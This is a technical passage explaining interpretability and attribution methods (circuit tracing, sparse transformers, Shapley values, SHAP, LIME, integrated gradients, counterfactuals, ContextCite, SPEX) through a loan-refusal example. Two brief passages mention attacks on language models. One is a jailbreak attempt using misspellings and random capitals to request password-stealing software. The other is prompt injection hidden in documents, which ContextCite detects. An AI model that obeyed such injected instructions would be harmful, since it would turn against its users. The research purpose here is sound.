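The largest gap concerns attention. A graph takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what information moved from one position to another but not why. One of Ameisen and colleagues' test prompts mentions Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt". The graph traces the model's next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally", but leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model picked out that word. Researchers already knew how this works from simpler models, where certain attention heads find a word that followed an earlier copy of the current one. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second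 World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Error terms also limit tracing because they influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so any path traced back to one ends there. In a typical graph that Ameisen and colleagues highlight, about 39% of the influence on the output started at error terms. The problem is worse with unusual text. When someone asked for password-stealing software using misspellings and random capitals, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes at the jumbled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a problem for studying attempts to trick a model, which often use strange text.

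A feature can also matter by being inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found features for "can't answer the question" that seem to be on by default and switch off when the prompt names a well-known person. To explain why a model invents facts about somebody, an analyst needs to know why those features stayed off, but a standard graph contains only active features. The researchers got around this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, which worked because they already suspected what to look for.

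For the refused applicant's letter, a graph might show how "income" raised the logit for "low". It probably could not show why the model used her income instead of her debts, because that choice may depend on attention.

### Tracing attention

An attention head compares a vector q_i from the current position with a vector k_j from an earlier one. If the residual stream at both positions is a sum of features, the comparison splits into pairs of features:

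q_i · k_j = Σ_s Σ_t (W_Q f_s) · (W_K g_t)

Here f_s is what feature s contributes to the vector at position i, and g_t is what feature t contributes at position j. In the Aunt Sally example, a pair such as "this word is Aunt" and "the word before this was Aunt" should account for much of the total. The disadvantage is the number of feature pairs, which is 10,000 for a single head and a single pair of positions if each position has 100 active features.

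Kamath and colleagues (2025) used this idea in an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, and added the results to attribution graphs. The method fills the gap in principle, but its output can still be hard to read. Researchers at OpenAI who reviewed it note that many attention heads usually contribute at once, so describing what one head does is rarely enough to explain the result.

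Others have since built tools on the same approach. In 2026 Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, released the OpenMOSS research group's version of circuit tracing, which includes attention. It traces pairs of features and also replaces the attention layers with a trained substitute, much as a transcoder replaces the feed-forward layers.

### Training a model to have readable circuits

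Developers can train a model to be less tangled from the start, rather than untangle a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights (the model's parameters) to zero, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model has little room to spread one concept over many neurons.

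Researchers trained sparse models, in which most parameters are zero, on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they used a learned search to find which nodes they could switch off by fixing them at their average values, balancing accuracy against circuit size. The circuit consists of the remaining nodes and the edges between them. A node here is very small, for example one neuron or one number that a layer reads from the residual stream, and an edge is a single nonzero parameter. At equal task accuracy, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

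One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe in full. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another neuron's value is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

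Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists, because the same number of brackets gives a lower average over more text. For example, two opening brackets might average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. When they tested this, the model did close long nested lists incorrectly, as did dense models of similar ability.

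Predicting a mistake that nobody had noticed is better evidence for an explanation than most studies in this field provide, because it tests the explanation on new inputs without changing the model's internals. Researchers also tested the remaining nodes in a more common way. The model still did the task when they switched off everything outside the circuit, but did badly when they switched off only the circuit.

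These were favourable cases, though, because the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple. Working through each by hand took about a day. Even the circuit for brackets touches hundreds of other connections that play no part in the task. For a third task, remembering whether a variable is a set or a piece of text, they could describe the general route but couldn't identify distinct parts that each did only one job.

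Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. If the total number of parameters stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero parameters fixed gives smaller circuits and a better model, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

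The researchers think sparse models might help explain dense ones. To test this, they trained a sparse model together with a dense one and added "bridges" that translate between their internal values at each layer. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where it should have written a double one. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

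*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters in weight-sparse models individually, far more than in dense models, and the zeros need no explanation. The models in this study are also small, and Pythia, the dense model used for comparison, has only 70 million parameters.

Attribution graphs explain a model only approximately, but they can be applied to models people use, whereas hardly anyone would want to use the sparsely trained models that researchers can explain almost completely. A lender that relies on a dense language model can't answer the refused applicant by explaining a separate sparse model, unless the bridges between the two models turn out to work far better than they have so far.

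### How large a model can researchers trace?

The most detailed published graphs of a commercial model are still those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't disclosed. Anthropic has also released open-source tools, which researchers first used on a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with one billion. Groups at Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode joined Anthropic in repeating and extending the work, and the results are on Neuronpedia. In 2026, Zhuo and colleagues trained transcoders for a model with eight billion parameters, though identifying a model's features is only the first step towards finding its circuits.

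Computing time is one obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for a two-billion-parameter model takes about 210 hours on one H100, a processor common in data centres. For a nine-billion-parameter model and five million features, they estimate about 3,844 hours, or 18 times as long. A company can afford that, but it is a lot for a university group, and the training has to be repeated for every new model.

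The graphs can also become too large to fit well in memory, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calculates edges only for the 7,500 most influential features on a prompt. The paper follows up a result on rhyme from Lindsey and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" from a poem, and ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began writing that next line. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for a different word in 25 other poems, the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for a planned rhyme in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed them.

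*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that receive pictures together with text. Software calculates the attribution graph, but human experts still derive the final circuit from it, one prompt at a time.

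## How much did each factor count towards an output?

Tracing a circuit can show which parts of a model worked together, but the refused applicant is more likely to ask how much her income, debts and missed payment each counted. To answer her, even someone who knows the formula must first choose a case to compare hers with and decide how to divide the points that her income and missed payment produce jointly.

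Suppose the lender compares her with a reference applicant who earns 2,000 euros a month, has one debt and has never missed a payment. The reference applicant's inputs are (2, 1, 0) and the score is 55. Her inputs are (3, 2, 1) and her score is 48, so the difference to divide among the three factors is −7 points.

### The Shapley value

One way to divide them is to turn the reference applicant into the refused one step by step and record how the score changes. Raising the income first takes the score from 55 to 65, so income counts +10. If the missed payment comes first, the score drops to 47, and the higher income then raises it only to 53, so income counts +6. There are six possible orders:

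| Order | Income | Debts | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debts, missed payment | +10 | −5 | −12 |
| Income, missed payment, debts | +10 | −5 | −12 |
| Debts, income, missed payment | +10 | −5 | −12 |
| Debts, missed payment, income | +6 | −5 | −8 |
| Missed payment, income, debts | +6 | −5 | −8 |
| Missed payment, debts, income | +6 | −5 | −8 |
| **Average** | **+8** | **−5** | **−10** |

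The averages in the last row are Shapley values, and they add up to −7. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. In symbols, the Shapley value of factor i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of factors, and S runs over every set of factors that leaves out i. The value function v(S) gives the output when the factors in S take their values from the case being explained and the others take their reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. For income, S can be empty (a share of 1/3), debts alone (1/6), the missed payment alone (1/6) or both (1/3). Multiplying the change income makes in each case by its share and adding the results gives 10/3 + 10/6 + 6/6 + 6/3 = 8.

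The main argument for this average is that no other division meets four conditions, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists:

- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to the difference from the reference.
- **Symmetry:** two factors that always have the same effect get the same contribution.
- **Uninformativeness:** a factor that never changes the output gets zero.
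- **Additivity:** if a model is the sum of two others, so are its contributions.

The loan model shows why these conditions leave only one answer. Compared with the first reference applicant, the formula becomes

score = 55 + 10a − 5b − 8c − 4ac

where a, b and c stand for income, debts and the missed payment. Each is 1 if the factor has the refused applicant's value and 0 if it has the reference value. Additivity allows an analyst to divide each term separately. The terms 10a, −5b and −8c involve one factor each and go entirely to that factor. In −4ac, income and the missed payment are interchangeable, so symmetry requires giving each of them −2. Income therefore gets 10 − 2 = 8 and the missed payment −8 − 2 = −10.

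The equal split is a convention, though. The lender could argue that all four points belong to the missed payment, because a higher income helps only applicants with a clean record. That division violates symmetry, but this doesn't show that it is wrong.

A simpler method starts from the refused applicant and returns one factor at a time to its reference value. This gives +6 for income, −5 for debts and −12 for the missed payment. Each number correctly describes one change, but they add up to −11 instead of −7 because adding them counts the joint −4 twice. *Null importance* (2026) makes the same distinction between removing a feature from the full model and averaging its contribution over all sets of features. The two methods can even differ on which features matter at all.

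### Compared with whom?

Now suppose the lender compares her with an applicant who earns 4,000 euros, has no debts and has never missed a payment. That applicant scores 80, so the difference to divide is −32 points. The Shapley values become −8 for income, −10 for debts and −14 for the missed payment.

Income's contribution is now negative because the reference applicant earns more than she does. It was positive when she was compared with someone who earns less. Both calculations are correct and use the same model. A letter that says "your income lowered your score" is therefore incomplete unless it describes the reference applicant. She may also take it to mean that a lower income would raise her score, when another thousand euros a month would add 6 points.

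*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices of reference: all zeros, the average of the data, cases drawn from the training data, or a reference suited to the type of input, such as a blurred version of a picture. None of these is neutral. Even the average can describe an impossible case, such as an applicant with 1.4 debts and 0.2 missed payments.

Many analysts use a group of references and average the results, which avoids depending on one odd case but can hide effects. If the lender's group were the two reference applicants above, income would get (8 − 8) / 2 = 0, although it affects her score in both comparisons. For a refusal letter, a typical approved applicant seems a sensible reference, because the refused applicant wants to know why she wasn't approved. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method"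 and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

### SHAP and missing features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the best-known use of Shapley values in AI. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated every explanation of this kind as a small model of its own:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ_i φ_i z_i

Each z_i is 1 if the explanation treats feature i as known and 0 if it treats it as missing, and φ₀ is the output when every feature is missing. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods share this form, and argued that only Shapley values combine three properties within it. The contributions must add up to the model's output, missing features must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. They considered symmetry redundant, but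 the later proof in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) includes a restricted form of it among the conditions.

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap from the data. There are two ways of doing this:

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

E stands for an average. The conditional version averages the outputs for cases that share the known values. The interventional version keeps the known values fixed and fills in the others with values from cases across the whole dataset, whether or not the combination is realistic.

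The late fee from the earlier example shows the difference. The lender charged it to everyone who missed a payment and to nobody else. For simplicity, suppose that all past customers earned 3,000 euros and had two debts, and that half of them missed a payment. In the version of the model that ignores the fee, their scores were 48 and 60, with an average of 54.

| Version | Missed payment | Late fee |
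|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −3 | −3 |
| Interventional | −6 | 0 |

In the conditional version, knowing about either the missed payment or the fee lowers the expected score from 54 to 48, and knowing about both lowers it no further. They split the −6 equally, so the fee gets −3 even though the formula doesn't contain it. In the interventional version the fee gets zero, but to calculate this the software has to run the model on applicants who missed a payment and paid no fee, a combination that never occurred. A complicated model may give strange scores for such inputs.

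Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only if the features are independent. The interventional version seems better for explaining what the model did, because a customer shouldn't be told that a fee counted against her when the model never used it. The conditional version instead shows which facts about her would lead someone to expect a low score. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version, but in their general-purpose methods they assume independence to make the calculation manageable, which turns it into the interventional version.

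Cost is the other difficulty. Exact Shapley values need the output for every set of features, and n features have 2ⁿ sets. The loan model needs eight, but a model with 30 features needs more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore runs the model on a sample of sets and fits g to the results by regression. A set of k known features gets the weight

π = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

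where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three gets 1/4 and a set of two gets 1/8, so the regression pays most attention to sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. For some models there are shortcuts. In a linear model with independent features, the contribution is simply the parameter times the distance from the average, b_i(x_i − average of x_i). TreeSHAP calculates exact values for models made of decision trees. For everything else, according to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), analysts still have to estimate once the number of features is medium or large, and the paper proposes one more way of doing so.

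### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one case. It creates variants of the case, runs the model on them and fits a small linear model g to the outputs. For a text, the variants leave out some of the words. For a picture, they replace patches with the average colour of their surroundings. As Lundberg and Lee describe it, LIME minimises

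L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the squared difference between the outputs of f and g over all variants. The function π gives variants close to the original more weight, and Ω penalises a complicated g.

The eight mixtures of the refused applicant and the first reference applicant can serve as variants. If we divide a variant's weight by three for each factor put back to its reference value, and leave out the penalty, the best fit has a constant of 57.25 and gives +7 to income, −5 to debts and −11 to the missed payment. These add up to 48.25, which differs slightly from the score being explained.

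The results also depend on how "close" is defined. If all eight variants count equally, income gets +8 and the missed payment −10, as with Shapley values. If only the nearest variants count, the two figures approach +6 and −12, the results of changing one factor at a time. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME because its users choose the weighting by rule of thumb. Their kernel fixes the weights so that the regression produces Shapley values, but this is an advantage only if you accept the conditions behind Shapley values.

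### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces separate steps with a smooth path from the reference input x′ to the explained input x. At every point on the path it measures how fast the output changes with each feature, and it adds up the results:

φ_j = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The fraction α of the path covered goes from 0 to 1. For the refused applicant and the first reference, the slope for income is 10 − 4α, which averages 8. The slope for debts is always −5, and the slope for the missed payment is −4(2 + α), which averages −10. All three features change by one unit, so the contributions are +8, −5 and −10, the same as the Shapley values.

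Shapley values and integrated gradients match here because the only interaction in the loan model is a plain product. If the model multiplied the missed payment by the square of income, and both were zero in the reference, Shapley values would split their joint effect equally, while integrated gradients would give two-thirds of it to income.

The applicant halfway along the path has an income of 2,500 euros, one and a half debts and half a missed payment. The formula gives this applicant a score, but the method assumes that the model's scores for such in-between cases are meaningful. It also needs slopes, which a neural network provides but a decision tree doesn't, because a tree's output changes in jumps.

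The method's great advantage is that it needs little computation. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) approximated the path with 20 steps and used 100 samples for LIME. For SHAP on tabular data, they used 500 sets of features and averaged each over 100 training cases, which comes to about 50,000 model runs for one explanation. The number of steps doesn't grow with the number of features, so the method remains practical for pictures and texts.

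### Quantitative Input Influence

A year before SHAP, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Quantitative Input Influence (QII) for reports on automated decisions. The university's announcement, *Transparency reports make AI decision-making accountable* (2016), describes a removal company that uses a model to hire staff. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated with each other and with being hired. QII also takes the interventional approach. To find out whether the model discriminates, it keeps a person's lifting ability fixed, varies the gender and checks whether the decision changes.

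QII also measures the joint influence of several inputs, because changing one alone may not change the outcome. An applicant who earns 1,000 euros, has two debts and has missed a payment scores 36 on the loan model. Without the debts the score would be 46, and without the missed payment it would be 40, so neither change alone is enough to get the loan. Both changes together raise the score to 50, which is enough. QII calculates what an input adds to each set it belongs to and averages the results with measures from game theory, such as the Shapley value. Users need permission to run the system and some knowledge of the training data, but not the code.

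Shapley values can also divide the decision instead of the score. Approval then counts as 1 and refusal as 0. Comparing the refused applicant with the first reference applicant, who was approved, gives Shapley values of +1/6 for income, −1/3 for debts and −5/6 for the missed payment. These add up to −1, the change from approval to refusal. The missed payment now counts two and a half times as much as the debts, whereas it counted twice as much when the score was divided. An explanation therefore has to state which output it divides as well as which reference it uses.

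### Showing interactions separately

An analyst doesn't have to split the joint points at all. Interaction indices assign a contribution to a pair or larger group of factors. For two factors i and j, the Shapley interaction index averages

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

over the sets S of other factors. The expression takes what both factors do together and subtracts what each does alone. For income and the missed payment, using the first reference, it is 53 − 65 − 47 + 55 = −4 without the refused applicant's debts and 48 − 60 − 42 + 50 = −4 with them. The full account is then +10 for income, −5 for debts, −8 for the missed payment and −4 for the combination of income and missed payment, which again makes −7.

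This is closer to how the model works than the plain Shapley values, and it fits in one sentence of the letter: a missed payment takes off more points at a higher income. But the index still depends on the choice of reference. If she is compared with the applicant who earns 4,000 euros, the interaction is +4, because her lower income reduces the number of points she loses for the missed payment.

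Patel's census model also has many pairs to score. Its 106 columns form 5,565 pairs, and groups of three would add nearly 200,000 more. An extension of TreeSHAP calculates scores for pairs in tree models. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a recent guide, sorts the available indices by whether they score single features, sets of features or sets of a certain size, and checks which formal conditions each one meets. Choosing an index again means choosing which conditions it should meet.

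### What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. For the refused applicant, any one of three simple changes would have led to approval: one fewer debt, no missed payment, or an income of about 3,334 euros.

The missed payment has the largest contribution, at −10 points, but she can't undo it. Income is next, at +8. Debts contribute only −5, yet paying off one debt would raise her score to 53 and get her the loan. A letter that lists contributions from largest to smallest would put her most useful option last.

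*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Provost, 2020) argues that importance scores such as those from SHAP and LIME are often the wrong tool for explaining decisions, because a feature can have a large score without affecting the decision. In the loan model, for example, an applicant with an income of 5,000 euros, no debts and a missed payment scores 70. Against the first reference, the missed payment contributes −14, more than it did for the woman who was refused, but the lender approves this applicant with or without it.

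Counterfactuals need no reference input and no rule for dividing joint points, and anyone who can run the system can check them. They depend on the cut-off, so they explain the lender's decision and not the model's score alone. A model with many inputs may have thousands of possible counterfactuals, and somebody has to decide which changes are realistic and which to mention. Provost proposes a procedure that searches for the most useful ones in a given context. A counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays the same, but if the applicant takes unpaid leave to sell her car and pay off the debt, her income may fall.

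Counterfactuals seem the better choice for a refusal letter, with contributions as background. An auditor who wants to know whether the model relies heavily on missed payments across thousands of applicants will learn more from contributions.

### Can contributions predict the effect of a change?

A positive contribution doesn't imply that more of the factor would raise the output, and a contribution of zero doesn't imply that the factor makes no difference, though many people use contributions as if they were counterfactuals. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for efficiency, and linear means that in a model without interactions each feature gets the contribution it would get on its own.

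Suppose a model uses only income, and the reference income is 2,000 euros. The contribution of an income of 3,000 euros must then be the score at 3,000 minus the score at 2,000. In one model, the score rises steadily by 10 points per thousand euros. In another, it rises by 12 points between 2,000 and 2,800 euros, then falls at a rate of 10 points per thousand, so it has lost 2 points by 3,000. Income contributes +10 in both models, so the +10 doesn't show whether a small pay rise would raise the applicant's score, as in the first model, or lower it, as in the second.

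The theorem generalises this. For any behaviour near the explained case and any contribution, there is a model that has both, because the contribution also depends on what the model does far away, near the reference. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a test that decides between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. If the test uses only the contributions, then in the worst case

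specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when the first behaviour is present. Someone who ignores the model and flips a coin can do just as well.

The theorem requires the feature to vary over a range that extends beyond the neighbourhood, with some reference values outside it. The set of possible models must also be rich enough, as neural networks are, to include functions made of a few straight pieces. The theorem does not apply to linear models because they behave the same way far away as they do nearby.

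This result describes the worst case, and training might rarely produce models as awkward as the ones in the proof. So Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether the contributions had correctly indicated how the output would change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME, which depend only on the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

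This matters when people treat a contribution as advice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival results. The theorem shows that the values alone can't support this conclusion, though it doesn't show that the conclusion was false.

Their alternative is to run the model again. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a small change in one feature, up to a distance δ, can move the output by at least ε, and no change in the feature moves the output by more than L times as much. With n random tries, the chance of noticing such an effect is

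sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give 92%. But the number grows quickly when features can act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs to get above 90% for ten pixels at once. For a bank's model with a handful of inputs, that makes rerunning the obvious choice.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features taken from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the loan example, a faithful ranking would put the missed payment first for one version of the model and the late fee first for another. The explanation may therefore change when the lender retrains the model, even though nothing about the applicant has changed. The paper presents this as a limit of explaining any single model, not as a fault of SHAP.

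### Zero for the feature that decides

Huang and Marques-Silva raised a more basic objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). Even exact Shapley values, with no estimation error, can give zero to a feature that determines the output and a larger value to one that makes no difference to it. A later paper with Létoffé has a very small example, a model with two yes-or-no features:

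| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is, so feature 1 seems to deserve all the credit. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) calculate the SHAP values in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, treating all four rows as equally likely. The average output is 0.75. It rises to 1 if only feature 1 is known and to 1.25 if only feature 2 is known. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 when it comes first and subtracts 0.25 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25.

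Huang and Marques-Silva define a feature as relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features that guarantees the output. Here that set contains only feature 1. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, but leaves open how common such functions are. This gap matters because the published examples are small models built by hand.

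One reply is that relevance and contribution are different measures, so it is unsurprising that they disagree. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this reply and answers that researchers had promoted Shapley values by claiming that a zero means no influence. Both arguments have merit. The uninformativeness condition requires a zero only for a feature that never changes the output, and feature 2 does change it when feature 1 is 0. But a zero doesn't show that a feature never changes the output, because its effects can cancel out, as they did for income when the lender averaged two reference applicants. The arithmetic is sound, but it is a mistake to read a zero as "this feature didn't matter". *Null importance* reaches a compatible conclusion from statistics: what a zero means depends entirely on the value function.

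The critics now mostly blame the value function. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), they write that the limitations don't come from Shapley values as such. Their fix keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the average output with a value v(S) that is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-feature example, feature 1 then gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. In general, a feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva still defend this version in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) and call the usual one critically flawed.

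Létoffé and colleagues show that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, even for some kinds of model whose ordinary SHAP values are quick to calculate. NP-hard means that no known method is fast in every case. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains that a cleverer algorithm probably won't help, because deciding whether a feature is relevant is already NP-hard for very simple classifiers, and any score that is zero for irrelevant features and no others would show which features are relevant.

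The 2024 paper also proposes a version that needs less computation. It runs the ordinary SHAP software on a modified model, whose output is 1 if the original output stays the same and 0 if it changes. On six small decision trees already known to cause problems, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, while the modified version did so in none. However, the modified version isn't guaranteed to avoid this error, because the same error can occur in models with yes-or-no outputs.

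For the refused applicant, the corrected scores give income, debts and the missed payment 1/3 each. All three are equally necessary to guarantee a refusal, since a high enough income, one debt fewer or a clean payment record would each have got her the loan. The scores reflect this correctly without a reference applicant, but they no longer show that a missed payment takes away 12 points and a debt only 5, or that a higher income would have helped.

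## Which passages did a language model rely on, in the prompt or in its training data?

The loan model's output is a number, which can be divided among its three factors. The lender's language model may take a hundred sentences as input and produce a letter. To find out which sentences it relied on, an analyst has to turn the letter into a number and decide what counts as removing a sentence.

### Scoring a text and removing a sentence

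The usual measure is the probability that the model would write the same statement again after the prompt is changed. Suppose the letter says "You needed 50 points". The analyst changes the prompt, adds the original letter up to that sentence, and multiplies the probabilities the model gives to each token of the sentence. This takes one run of the model and no random sampling. However, the probability can also fall because the model would now word the same fact differently, such as "The minimum was 50".

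Removing a sentence can mean deleting it, replacing it with a placeholder or blocking attention to it, and these aren't equivalent. If the lender's policy includes "Applicants need at least 50 points. This does not apply to existing customers", deleting the first sentence leaves "This" referring to whatever came before.

The simplest test, called leave-one-out, removes each sentence in turn, so a prompt with 100 sentences needs 100 extra runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that long prompts need fewer if the model is "stable", which roughly means that the joint effects of removing many parts together fade quickly. The number of runs then depends only on the error ε that the analyst accepts, and grows in proportion to

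√(log(1/ε)) / ε

Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of runs needed, but doubling the prompt's length does not increase it. The paper also proves that no method with the same kind of access can do better. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one because it also calculates gradients. The paper tests the method only on a small retrieval task with a one-billion-parameter model.

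Leave-one-out can miss passages that repeat the same information, and reducing the number of runs doesn't fix this. If the cut-off of 50 appears on both the policy page and a page of frequently asked questions, removing either page doesn't change the answer because the other is still in the prompt. Both pages get a score of zero, although the answer depends on having one of them.

### ContextCite

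Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoid this by removing many sentences at once:

1. Split the prompt's documents into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. Run the model and record the probability p of the original statement.
4. Convert p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear formula better.
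5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 32 times.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the log odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's parameter is its score.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large parameters and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

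With invented probabilities, the two pages that state the cut-off might give these results:

| Policy page | Questions page | Probability of "You needed 50 points" | Log odds | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 90% | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Kept | Removed | 90% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Removed | Kept | 90% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Removed | Removed | 10% | −2.2 | −1.1 |

Without the penalty, the best linear fit gives each page a score of 2.2, so neither is overlooked. But every prediction is off by 1.1, because a sum of separate effects can't represent a case where either page alone is enough.

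Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a whole Wikipedia article, questions requiring several documents (HotpotQA), and summaries of news articles. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the statement's probability fell. They also calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and average attention.

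These tests and the method both measure importance by the effect of removing a source, so the tests somewhat favour the method. A more independent test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

### Passages that matter together

SPEX adds the interactions that a linear fit leaves out. It writes the output as

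f = F₀ + Σ F_i s_i + Σ F_ij s_i s_j + …

where s_i is 1 if passage i is present and −1 if it is removed. The two pages give f = 1.1 + 1.1s₁ + 1.1s₂ − 1.1s₁s₂, which reproduces all four log odds exactly. The negative last term indicates that the pages are redundant. It would be positive if the model needed both.

A prompt with 100 sentences has 161,700 groups of three, too many to test individually. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few groups matter. They use an error-correcting code, a technique for sending messages over noisy lines, to choose which sentences to remove in each test. Each important group then produces a distinct pattern of changes in the outputs, which the software decodes to identify the group.

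SPEX was tested on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small classifier, and on two question-answering datasets with a Llama 3.2 model of three billion parameters. On long inputs, it reconstructed the models' outputs for randomly masked prompts up to about 20% better than methods that score each part separately. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest group of three was exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, a 2026 critique, points out that people marked a set of text without indicating how its parts combine, while SPEX reports combinations, so agreement on the parts doesn't confirm the combination.

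Identifying combinations of words can also help explain a model's mistakes. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the word "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful combination of both mentions of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". The model may have been answering the famous version of the puzzle.

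SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of inputs matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too, and more than 80% of the subgroups they checked were also among the strongest terms. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's responses to masked prompts and then extracts the interactions from the trees.

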